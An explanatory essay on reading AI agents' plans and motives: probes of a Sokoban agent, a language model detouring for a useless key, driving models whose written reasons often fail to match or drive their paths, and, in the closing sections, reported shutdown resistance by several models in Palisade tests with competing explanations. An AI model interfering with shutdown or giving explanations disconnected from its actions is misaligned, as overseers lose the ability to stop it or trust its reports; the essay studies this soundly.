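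The row for the agent's direction shows that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to establish what the network uses to choose a step. A display based on that probe would often be right about where the agent was going to walk, but changing the reading hardly ever changed the walk, so the network may not use this information. In Sokoban, the routes of the boxes largely determine where the player has to walk, so the agent's path may be a by-product of a plan about boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the box directions as the plan because those directions contain most of what is needed to solve a level.

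This seems to conflict with the success of the edits to the agent's path in the specially built levels, but the experiments differed. Those levels offered two workable routes, and Bush and colleagues edited several squares along them. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box or agent was at that moment. They point out that the activations for other squares still contained the old plan, so the network had contradictory information. They also counted whether an edit changed a particular action, whereas Bush and colleagues counted whole levels. The network's use of its plan for walking may fall somewhere between what the 7.1 and 90 per cent figures suggest.

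The teams also differ on how the network chooses its plan. Bush and colleagues think it searches, evaluating routes as it builds them. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each possible plan and found none. They suspect, with low confidence, that the network uses rules of thumb to improve a plan without comparing several complete ones.

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes some of this machinery. It reports that the network stores its future moves in particular channels, with one set for each direction. A high activation at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that channel's direction. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a box's position, so they extend a route square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values.

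The plan in these channels comes close to meeting Fodor's demand for an explicit representation that helps cause behaviour. But none of these studies found an activation that represents the goal of getting boxes onto targets. That goal shows in how the network builds its plans, much as the chess program's preference for early queen moves showed only in how it played.

### Pacing and keeping to a plan

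The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it does this mostly in the first few steps of a level, and they think it usually does so to gain time to plan. When a circle began, the box probe's F1 score was about 51, compared with 68 at the same point in other games, which suggests a poorly formed plan. During the circle, the score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 on other steps. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

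Someone watching only the agent's moves could easily conclude that it was wandering. A display of its planned box pushes, decoded from its network, would show routes extending as it moved, which would give a supervisor good reason not to interrupt it.

Because the network has a memory, a plan can also last from one move to the next. When two plans were equally good, Taufeeque and colleagues could lock the agent into either one by editing its activations. When they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually found a better one and followed it. This behavior partly resembles commitment in Bratman's sense.

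However, this network keeps revising its plan at every tick, whereas a committed agent would stop reconsidering. Researchers could test the network's commitment much as they could test the Overcooked agent with a dish, by waiting until a plan had formed, making another route very slightly shorter, and seeing whether the agent switched.

### A language model and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model receives a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal square. Its instructions are to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it writes out some reasoning before giving one move. Here the assigned goal is known, and the researchers want to find out whether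 the model is pursuing it even when it makes mistakes.

The agent's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When the researchers added a key and a locked door that blocked the way, the agent collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In other grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

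Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in a game, and that the instructions don't always override this. The agent may also have sometimes followed advice that didn't apply, since the instructions for these grids explained how to use keys and doors. Either way, a display reading "going to the goal square" would have been right about where the agent ended up in 98.9 per cent of the runs without a door, but would have left out the detours.

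### The map and the next few moves

The researchers trained probes to recover the model's map of the grid from its activations. Each probe takes the activations and a square's coordinates and predicts what is there. Just before the model began to reason, a linear probe was right about only 39.1 per cent of squares. A probe with an extra layer reached about 75 per cent on grids of the same size. This probe can do more calculation of its own, so its success is weaker evidence that the model has a ready-made map than the same accuracy from a linear probe would be.

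The decoded map is blurred, tending to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, and it shows walls poorly. But the most likely positions it gave for the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on 15-by-15 grids. The map's accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent after the model had finished reasoning. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning may shift the model's activations away from representing the layout and towards representing the next move.

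A separate probe, designed to read the next ten moves at once, gave results that fit this explanation. It got the first move right 66.5 per cent of the time using activations from after the reasoning and 41.5 per cent using activations from before it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3 per cent of the time, and activations from before the reasoning were better for this. Guessing would get all five right about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the activations contain some trace of a longer plan, although a display of the next five moves would contain an error more than nine times out of ten.

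By contrast, the box probe in Sokoban could decode at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The difference may arise because the language model has no settled five-move plan to decode, rather than because its probe is weak. The model reasons again before every move and chooses its output with some randomness.

Arghal and colleagues also replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once did change it, when done either for the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its answer. But replacing everything the model has computed from the description of the grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid. The test therefore provides little evidence about where the model stores its map,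 or whether it uses the map that the probe decodes to choose its moves.

### A mistaken map or a different goal

Suppose the agent turns left when the goal is on the right. It may be going somewhere else, or it may be mistaken about where the goal is. A decoded map can help separate these explanations because it indicates what the agent believes before it moves.

Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like ones. These moves look like those of an agent that has the right goal but an inaccurate map. An operator would correct them by giving the agent better information, which wouldn't help if the agent wanted the key.

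The 57.9 per cent figure may be misleading. Overall, the real grid accounted for about 87 per cent of the agent's moves, and the decoded map for 82.5 per cent. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid, so the probe must often have made errors that the model didn't share. Some of the agent's mistakes will also match a faulty map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Researchers could estimate the effect of chance by moving the goal on the real map a similar distance in random directions and counting how many of the agent's mistakes would be correct moves on these altered maps.

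To allow for the blur, Arghal and colleagues also accepted a move if it was correct for any of several likely positions of the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then explained more moves than the real grid did, partly because each added position gives a move another chance to count as correct.

The same method could help explain why the agent turns towards the key. If the decoded map put the goal in the right place and the agent still turned towards the key, a mistake about the goal's position would not explain the move. The operator would then have better grounds for saying that something other than the goal square was attracting the agent.

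### From information to attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a complete display of this kind a thought log, a running list of what a system believes, wants, intends and so on. The log of a chess program might show the goal of winning, then a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, then the goal of making that move. A log needs whole propositions, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing either an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also has to show the system's attitude to each proposition, because expecting a war is very different from trying to bring one about.

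Chalmers identifies two principles that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. One appeals to information, meaning what the state correlates with, and the other to use, meaning what the state makes the system do. It is widely believed that neither is enough alone, and many theories now combine them. Probes measure the information in a state, and interventions test its use. The box directions in Sokoban do well on both tests, but the agent's directions in the harder levels do well only with probes.

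The idea of use also gives a rough test for wanting something. A system wants an outcome if its actions would bring about that outcome, assuming its beliefs were true. Comparing the language model's moves with its decoded map is an attempt to apply this test, with the map treated as the model's beliefs.

Unlike Fodor, Chalmers does not require beliefs and goals to be sentences in a language of thought. He is willing to say that a thermostat has a goal, in a broad sense that doesn't imply a mind. On this approach, we can label a network's goal in a display without deciding whether the network has mental states, but we still need evidence that we have identified the goal correctly.

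Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs because training a probe requires correct labels. Researchers know where the goal square is, so they can label a map, but they can't label recordings with a network's real goal when that is what they are trying to find out. The Sokoban researchers avoided this problem by using the agent's later moves as labels. This works for plans the agent carries out, but it doesn't directly check the routes that appeared on the board and then vanished, because the agent never followed them. Reading those routes as abandoned plans assumes that the arrows mean the same thing while a plan is forming as they do once it is complete.

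A probe can also assign only the labels its designers chose. The map probe could label a square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid, so it couldn't have identified a key. Chalmers thinks sparse auto-encoders, which break activations down into a long list of features without being given labels, are more promising for finding something unexpected. Many of these features seem to represent concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but it isn't clear that any represent goals.

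He also distinguishes attitudes active at a given moment from standing ones. Roughly, a network holds active attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. This may be why researchers could find a Sokoban plan without finding the goal behind it. The plan changes from level to level, so the network has to keep it in its activations. The tendency to push boxes onto targets never changes, so training could have built it into the weights, where a probe of the activations might not find it.

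### A probe as a live display

If engineers ran the box probe during play and drew its arrows on a supervisor's screen, the arrows would be least reliable at the start of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each game out of the probe's data because the network was still forming its plan. But a bad push at this stage can make the level unsolvable, so this is also when a supervisor would most want a warning. The display could draw each arrow faintly until it had stayed the same for several ticks.

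Bush and colleagues show examples of sensible-looking plans decoded from the network in unfamiliar levels, some with extra boxes and targets and others with walls that appear or disappear during play. They chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such readings are wrong.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, on boards larger than their network normally accepts. The last part of the network works only with 10-by-10 boards, so they removed it and used probes to read the next move from the rest. On ordinary boards, the probes' moves matched the original network's 83 per cent of the time in the training levels and 77.9 per cent of the time in new levels of medium difficulty. Without retraining, the remaining network and probes solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than 10 squares in both width and height, compared with 221 of 486 levels within the usual size.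 The probes could therefore still read useful moves from the activations on some much larger boards.

They also tried long zig-zag corridors, which are simple but need a long plan. The combination solved these on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much time it had to compute. A supervisor who had watched it succeed on the smaller boards would have had no warning. The scores don't show whether the network stopped planning correctly or the probes stopped reading its plan correctly. The display might therefore have accurately shown a bad plan, or it might have shown a plan that the network didn't have.

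Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to distinguish language models trained with sparse feedback from those trained with dense feedback. When given models trained with an intermediate amount, which was not in its training data, the classifier placed them between the two extremes, though the researchers report some noise. They could check its answers because they knew how each model had been trained, but an operator has no such record of a network's goals.

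A more basic problem is that a probe can track the wrong thing when two things always occur together in its training data, as the matching altimeter readings did for the aircraft trained over the sea. Suppose the aircraft's policy relies on the radio altimeter. Engineers train a probe over the sea to read the height the policy is using, but the probe happens to learn from activations that follow the barometric altimeter. It will be right on every test flight over the sea. When the aircraft crosses the edge of the 800-foot plateau, the radio altimeter drops to 1,200 feet and the policy begins to climb, while the probe's display still shows the target height of 2,000 feet.

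The engineers could discover this before the aircraft left the sea. They would edit the activations that the probe reads until the display showed 1,200 feet, then check whether the policy tried to climb. If it kept the aircraft level, they would know that the policy didn't use the displayed height.

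## Self-driving cars that show a planned path and a reason

Researchers had to train probes to see what the Sokoban network was planning. Many driving networks don't need probes, because their output is already a plan. Such a network takes in camera images and produces a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds, which a screen can show as a line on the road ahead. Some also write a sentence explaining the manoeuvre, and engineers call these vision-language-action models.

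Suppose the line curves left and the text reads "nudging left to pass the parked van". A driver could learn from this where the car is about to go, which manoeuvre it is carrying out, and why. The display could be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, the car might move left as shown, but because of the lane markings rather than the van.

### What the line may stand for

The line on the car's screen may show the path that the network has just sent to the controls. Or separate software may draw it, perhaps by smoothing the path so that it doesn't flicker, or by tracing the middle of the lane. On an ordinary stretch of road, these lines look the same. They differ when the network plans something odd, which is when the driver most needs to know the plan. Engineers can compare the points sent to the controls with the points on the screen, but a driver can't tell by looking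 which kind of line it is.

Even a line that shows the network's real output is only a forecast of where the car will go. The car's low-level controllers usually smooth the planned path as they follow it, and the network soon replaces it with a new one.

### From camera images to a path

NVIDIA gives a detailed account of one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model takes in two seconds of video from two forward-facing cameras, the car's recent motion and sometimes a route. It first writes a reason. A smaller network, the action expert, then works out the path by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in steps:

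x_{t+δ} = x_t + δ · v(x_t, o, r)

Here x is a list of 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, o is what the model has observed, and r is the reason it has written. The function v is the adjustment the action expert has learned to make. With δ = 0.2, going from t = 0 to t = 1 takes five steps. A simple model of a moving vehicle then turns the result into 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart, so the path covers a little over six seconds.

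The formula includes both the observations and the reason. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert can use everything the matching layer of the main network has computed about the images, the motion and the reason. The action expert could therefore rely on the reason, or work from the images and ignore the reason.

A full pass takes 99 milliseconds on one of NVIDIA's graphics processors, including 70 to write a 40-token reason, so the model could replace its plan about ten times a second. Its inputs don't include its previous path or reason, so an earlier plan can affect a new one only through what the car has already begun to do. The reason shown on the screen may therefore describe a plan that the model drops a moment later, as with the Overcooked agent's announcements.

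These measurements may not apply to cars on sale. *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving*, a trade-press report, says that NVIDIA intends the Alpamayo models mainly as teachers that developers use to train smaller models for their vehicles. NVIDIA did drive a test car with Alpamayo-R1 on city streets. The newest model in the family, Alpamayo 2 Super, is much larger, and its weights came out on 4 August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*.

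### How far ahead to trust the line

Researchers usually test a planned path by comparing it with what a human driver did in the same situation. A small version of Alpamayo-R1, given no route, was off by an average of 0.28 metres over the first three seconds and 0.96 metres over six. These scores count only the closest of the six paths the model produced in each test. When NVIDIA scored the most likely path instead, the average error was about 2 metres. A screen would probably show only one path, and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) notes that Alpamayo 1, the first public release, produces only one by default.

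None of these figures measures whether the car follows the displayed line. A human driver might overtake a van where the model plans to wait behind it. The model's path would score badly because it differs from the human's, but the line would still accurately predict the car's movement if the car did wait. To test the display, engineers would let the model drive and compare each line with the car's actual position over the next six seconds.

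NVIDIA did let the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios, but measured safety instead. The car left the road in 11 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for a version that wrote no reasons. It had close encounters with other road users in 3 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the other version, a difference well within the margin of error. The model may have driven better because it used its reasons, or because learning to write them trained it to extract more information from the images.

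### Reasons written by an onlooker

To teach the model to write reasons, NVIDIA collected 700,000 video segments of people driving and added a reason to each. The reasons came from annotators, not the drivers. An annotator first looked at the two seconds before the driver acted and picked out things that might matter, such as a red light or a stopped car. The annotator then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's manoeuvre from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence linking it to its causes. People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

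The sentences are therefore intention ascriptions of the kind Dennett described, made by an observer of someone else's behaviour. The model learns to write what an onlooker would write about a good driver in that scene. It also learns to drive like the drivers described, so its sentences may well fit its own behaviour, but this stage of training doesn't check whether they do.

Onlookers can also get the causes wrong. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark which objects were affecting the car in 3,189 recorded driving samples. Human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of the results, most often because the model had counted something irrelevant as a cause. NVIDIA used other models and instructions, so its error rate may differ.

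### Rewarding agreement

After this training, the path often failed to match the reason. In one example, the reason given was to stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore trained the model further with reinforcement learning. A program sorted each path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and looked for the intended movements in the text. The model got a reward of 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 otherwise. It also got separate rewards for the quality of the reason and for the path itself.

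These are the results for a small version of the model:

| Training | Path error | Grade for the reason (out of 5) | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows the risk of judging these systems by how sensible their explanations sound. The grade measures how closely the model's reason resembles the annotator's. When NVIDIA rewarded only that resemblance, the model got better at explaining what the human driver had done, but its planned path matched its explanation less often.

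The agreement reward fixed much of this, but a score of 0.83 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Cars often stay in lane at a steady speed, so a reason taken from another scene would sometimes match by chance. Researchers could measure how often by shuffling the reasons among the scenes. The rule also checks only what the car does, so "slowing for the pedestrian" counts as a match even if the car is slowing for a red light.

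### Writing "left" and steering right

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a simpler test on Alpamayo-1.5, a later model with 10 billion parameters. In the 155 scenes where the model's reason specified a move to the left or right, the researchers checked which side its path ended on. The path agreed with the reason in 71 scenes and contradicted it in 84. Tossing a coin would give about 78 agreements, give or take six, so the stated direction did not help predict the path. Another model, AutoVLA, did much better.

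This result may differ so much from 0.83 partly because the two tests used different models, scenes and rules. The second test also left out every scene where the model planned to go straight, where agreement is easiest. And because it was based only on where the path ended, a car that nudged left on a road bending right could count as a contradiction. This could explain some of the 84 cases, though AutoVLA's better result suggests that the test is still of some use.

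A display that only has to show the manoeuvre could avoid the problem by applying NVIDIA's sorting rules to the path. The label "slowing, steering left" would then be right whenever the path was right. However, the same basic movements can begin different manoeuvres. Steering left could start a lane change or a brief swerve around a van. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* lists basic movements, or "meta-actions", among the outputs of Alpamayo 2 Super. If the model generates these separately from the path, engineers will need to check that the two agree.

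### Changing the reason

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes two standards for a stated reason. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness by comparing reasons and actions that the model has already produced. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the action to depend on the reason, so that if someone rewrote the reason to call for a right turn, the car would turn right. In the strictest version, the observations influence the action only through the reason:

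observations → reason → action

Alpamayo-R1 doesn't have this structure, since its action expert can also use the images directly. Without them it would probably drive badly, because 40 tokens of text can't describe the exact shape of a road. The model could still choose between braking and turning based on the reason, and use the images for the details.

Chembu and colleagues tested this with Alpamayo-1.5 in a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light. They replaced the model's reason with five others. One described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, another described a red light that called for emergency braking, and the other three called for hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The path didn't change. Removing the reason made no noticeable difference either.

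They repeated the test on OpenREAD, another driving model, whose path also stayed the same whichever reason it was given, as long as it had the camera images. When they hid the images, the five reasons began to shift its path in different directions, and hiding the car's recent motion as well strengthened the effect. Even then, Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change with the reason. If its action expert used the text at all, the text would probably have some effect with everything else hidden. The model may have learned to make no use of the reasons, but it would be worth checking that the replacement text reached the action expert.

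The test also used only one scene, and the new reasons were false. The cameras showed a green light, and most passengers would want the car to rely on its cameras over a stated reason that contradicts them. Researchers could learn more from scenes with two reasonable options, such as passing a slow cyclist or waiting behind. A reason that favoured one option could then affect the path without contradicting the images.

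In a larger test, Chembu and colleagues used the prompt to describe a change to the scene, such as a red light, and compared the new path with the original in 1,000 cases. The path stayed nearly the same in 89 per cent of cases for RecogDrive and 98.7 per cent for Orion, but in 34 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo's path changed appropriately in 16.8 per cent of cases. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that text never affects Alpamayo's path. But most of the prompts were about an alternative past instead of the future, and this unfamiliar format may have changed the path by itself.

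*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) supports the view that these models make little use of their reasons. The study used a set of driving questions with reasoning written to match the planned path. Removing the reasoning hardly affected the planning scores, while removing data on the car's own motion and its navigation instructions lowered them a lot. This makes sense if a model can earn most of its score by continuing what the car is already doing, since a car that has been slowing for two seconds will probably keep slowing.

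### What would make a reason true

A driver who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" probably wants to know whether the pedestrian affected the planned path, not whether the sentence did. The model could react to the pedestrian in the images and separately write a sentence about the same pedestrian. The sentence would then be true even though changing it would not change the path. People's explanations can be like this too, since a driver often brakes before putting the reason into words.

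The better test is therefore to change the scene. Chembu and colleagues define an object X as an active cause of a car's behaviour if

S(scene) ≠ S(scene without X)

where S is the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading. They use this definition to label recorded drives, but engineers could apply it to a model by editing the pedestrian out of the camera images. If the path still slowed, the pedestrian probably wasn't why. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* also alters what the model sees, as well as what it writes.

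The definition fails when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If a pedestrian is crossing and the light is red, the car will stop even if engineers remove one of them, so by this test neither is a cause. To detect both causes, the engineers would have to remove each separately and then both together. An explanation that named only the pedestrian would be incomplete, though a driver might not mind.

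The reward for agreement may even make a model less likely to give the right cause. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 per cent of Chembu and colleagues' questions about causes correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent for a general-purpose model from the family it was built on. They suspect that the agreement reward trained it to favour explanations that suit typical driving. However, they compared only three models trained with reinforcement learning and didn't retrain any of them. They also counted answers in the wrong format as mistakes, so the score may understate the model's ability to identify causes.

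### One output for the statement and the action

Some researchers hope to make statements match actions more closely by having a single model produce both together. Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* that robots should learn to be transparent as part of learning to act. They trained a model on nearly 400,000 captioned video segments of a robot arm pushing blocks around a table. When asked for its "immediate next step and action", the model writes a short description followed by special tokens that encode the arm's movement. It generates both as one sequence, so whichever comes second can draw on the first.

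They report that this often improved the movements as well. With extra training on questions about robots, the cosine similarity between the model's movements and an expert's was 0.16 when the model also wrote a description, and 0.01 when it produced only the movement. (A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation.) Without the extra training, writing a description helped when the model's tokens divided each direction of movement into 10 or 25 steps, but not 50. Even 0.16 is very low. If every movement were off by the same angle, that angle would be about 81 degrees, and 90 degrees would be no better than chance.

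The order of the description and the movement also matters for a display. A description generated first can guide the movement, while one generated second can report a movement the model has already generated, which may be what an onlooker needs. In tests by Wulff and colleagues, putting the movement first gave slightly better movements and mixed results for the wording. They compared the descriptions with human captions and the movements with the expert's, but didn't compare the model's descriptions with its own movements, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees a match. Producing both in a single output makes agreement easier to learn, but Alpamayo-R1 also learned reasons and paths as one sequence and still needed a separate reward to make them agree.

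### Time to take over

A driver shown a six-second path can get less than six seconds' warning of a crash. If the network plans a safe path until the car is one second from a barrier and then plans a path into it, she gets one second's warning. Engineers could measure the warning time in simulated crashes by finding when the line first showed the collision and kept showing it until impact. If the network fails to detect the barrier, the line may run straight through it much earlier, and a driver watching both the line and the road could notice the mistake before the crash.

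The written reason takes much longer to use. Forty tokens is about 30 words, which most people need seven or eight seconds to read. By then the car has passed the end of the path the reason explained, and the model could have written 70 newer reasons. Li and colleagues recommend explaining an agent's reasoning while it is planning or uncertain, and using short cues while it is acting, because too much information can get in the way when time is short. A driver might not be able to use much more than "yielding to cyclist".

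A computer could compare the path with the reason faster than a driver can. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that check, while the car is driving, whether the path carries out the stated reason. In NVIDIA's test, the small Alpamayo-R1's path and reason did not match in 17 per cent of passes. At that rate on the road, a monitor checking ten times a second would find a mismatch almost twice a second on average. It would need to ignore brief mismatches to avoid constant alarms. It would also miss cases where the model overlooks a cyclist, writes "keeping lane, road clear" and drives straight on, because the path matches the reason.

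Whether displaying a planned path and a reason helps people take over in time depends on drivers as well as models. An experiment should include faults that appear in the path, faults that appear only in the reason, and faults that appear in neither. Faults that appear in neither matter most for safety, because a driver who relies on the display may look at the road less. If she then takes over later than a driver with no display, showing the path will have made the car more dangerous, even if the path is usually right. The experiment should also count how often drivers take over when nothing is wrong.

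## Testing the motives ascribed to language-model agents

A self-driving car's written reason covers a few seconds of driving, whereas a language-model agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and run programs, may work on one task for days. When such an agent does something alarming, people want to know its motive, the outcome it was trying to bring about, because they expect to be able to use it to predict what the agent will do next. As with the CoinRun agent, the same behaviour often fits several motives. Researchers can sometimes distinguish between them by changing one feature of the situation and watching what the agent does.

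### A maths test that ends early

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave several models a series of basic maths problems. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that after the third problem, a warning said the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next one. Palisade had asked the models to allow this. OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time. When Palisade removed the request to allow shutdown, Claude 3.7 Sonnet interfered in 3 of 100 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9, according to Hackread's *ChatGPT o3 Resists Shutdown Despite Instructions, Study Claims*.

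Many commentators interpreted the models' resistance to shutdown as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about whether to prioritize finishing their task or complying with a request that could stop them finishing it. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports their investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's written reasoning suggested a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be the main goal. When the researchers added to the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

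Palisade Research had already tried firmer wording on its own set of models in *Shutdown resistance*. The mildest request begins with "please", a stronger one uses "YOU MUST", and the strongest adds that allowing shutdown should take priority over any other instruction. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted under the clearest. Palisade's researchers made the same point in reply to Google DeepMind, saying that giving shutdown precedence had not eliminated resistance in their tests.

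*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) later reported Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with shutdown, some models interfered up to 97 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about one point. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. System prompts contain developers' standing instructions and normally carry more authority, so this result counts against the idea that the models only needed to know which instruction ranked higher.

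The two groups disagreed less than this suggests. Palisade's researchers said they had never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive. They also said they agreed with Nanda that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete the task. The two groups still disagreed about how much of the resistance clearer wording would remove, which seems to depend heavily on the model.

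### What each motive predicts

A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's post about the 2025 tests, proposed another motive. Developers train reasoning models on tasks that a program grades automatically, and the commenter suspected that the models behave as if a hidden grader were still there. On this view, a model resists because it expects to lose marks for an unfinished test. The commenter predicted that describing a grading scheme that took the shutdown instruction into account could prevent the resistance.

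That makes four candidate motives, if confusion counts as one. Here is what each would lead a model to do after a change to the test, assuming that the motive is strong enough to outweigh an ordinary instruction:

| Change to the test | Wants to keep running | Wants the problems solved | Unsure which instruction comes first | Wants a good grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives shutdown priority | Resists | Resists | Complies | Depends on what it thinks earns marks |
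| Another program will solve the remaining problems | Resists | Complies | Probably complies | Depends on who gets the marks |
| The warning comes after the last problem | Resists | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| The prompt offers full marks for allowing shutdown | Resists | Resists | Probably complies | Complies |

Google DeepMind's experiment corresponds to the first row. Gemini's compliance fits the third motive best, but a commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggested that the model might recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, yet not consider this a strong enough reason to override an explicit order. In that case, a model with a weak motive would comply just as a model with none would. Some readers also doubted that the original instructions were ambiguous. A pupil who is told to take a quiz, but to give up her pen if anyone comes to take it,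 would hardly be confused about whether to hide the pen.

A reply in the same discussion distinguishes two possible meanings of self-preservation. A model may resist a shutdown because it would interrupt the model's current task, or because training has left the model inclined to keep itself running whatever it is doing. According to the reply, the results are consistent with the first motive alone but don't rule out the second. The third row of the table would be a better test of the second, because by then the model has no problems left to solve.

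### Plants that would have grown anyway

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a formal definition of intention that works similarly. An agent intends its action to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Their example is Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

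The definition compares the agent's actual policy π with an alternative π̂:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have made them

Suppose Alice values growing plants at 10 and the effort of watering them at −1. Watering gives her 9 and staying indoors gives her 0, so she waters. If the plants were guaranteed to grow anyway, staying indoors would give her 10 and she would stop watering, so she intends the growth. Watering also wets the path. If only a wet path were guaranteed, staying indoors would still give her 0 and she would still water, so the wet path is a side effect.

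Some actions have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, but she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore let Y contain several outcomes, but require that no smaller set would pass the test. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but which gave her no reason to donate.

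Under this definition, an agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. According to Ward and colleagues, it intends all of these, because it could skip any step that was guaranteed to happen without its action. So a robot can intend to stay switched on even if its only goal is to fetch coffee.

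Ward and colleagues' notion of intention differs from Bratman's and concerns the reason for which an agent acts. They treat commitment as covered because a policy already determines the agent's later decisions. This is a weaker requirement than Bratman's, since every policy, even one that changes course at each step, determines what the agent will do in every situation.

### What would make shutdown acceptable

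The same arithmetic helps with the shutdown dispute. Suppose that, for a model, having all the problems solved has a value of 10, disobeying the shutdown request has a value of −1, and staying on afterwards has some unknown value s. Resisting gives it 9 + s and complying gives it 0. If another program will solve the problems whatever the model does, resisting still gives it 9 + s but complying gives it 10, so complying is at least as good when s is no more than 1.

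A model that stops resisting under this change was resisting mainly to get the problems solved. If it still resists, staying on must be worth more than 1 to it, or it must want something else that nobody has guaranteed, such as credit for solving the problems itself. Asking whether the model intends to stay on is less useful because it intends this in either case. Like the coffee robot, it can't finish its task if it is shut down.

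Google DeepMind's extra sentence raised the penalty for disobedience in this arithmetic, without guaranteeing anything. If the penalty rose from 1 to 12, resisting would give the model s − 2, so it would comply as long as s was below 2, even if it placed some value on staying on. Resistance would also vanish if the model had misunderstood the request, so we can't tell from the result whether the sentence corrected a misunderstanding or only made the order stronger.

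Researchers don't know a model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. By this test, the CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, because putting a coin directly in front of it did not change where it ran. They prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original if the agent chooses optimally under every change to its environment and departs from its alternative policy only for a strictly better result. They argue that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, comes close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful.

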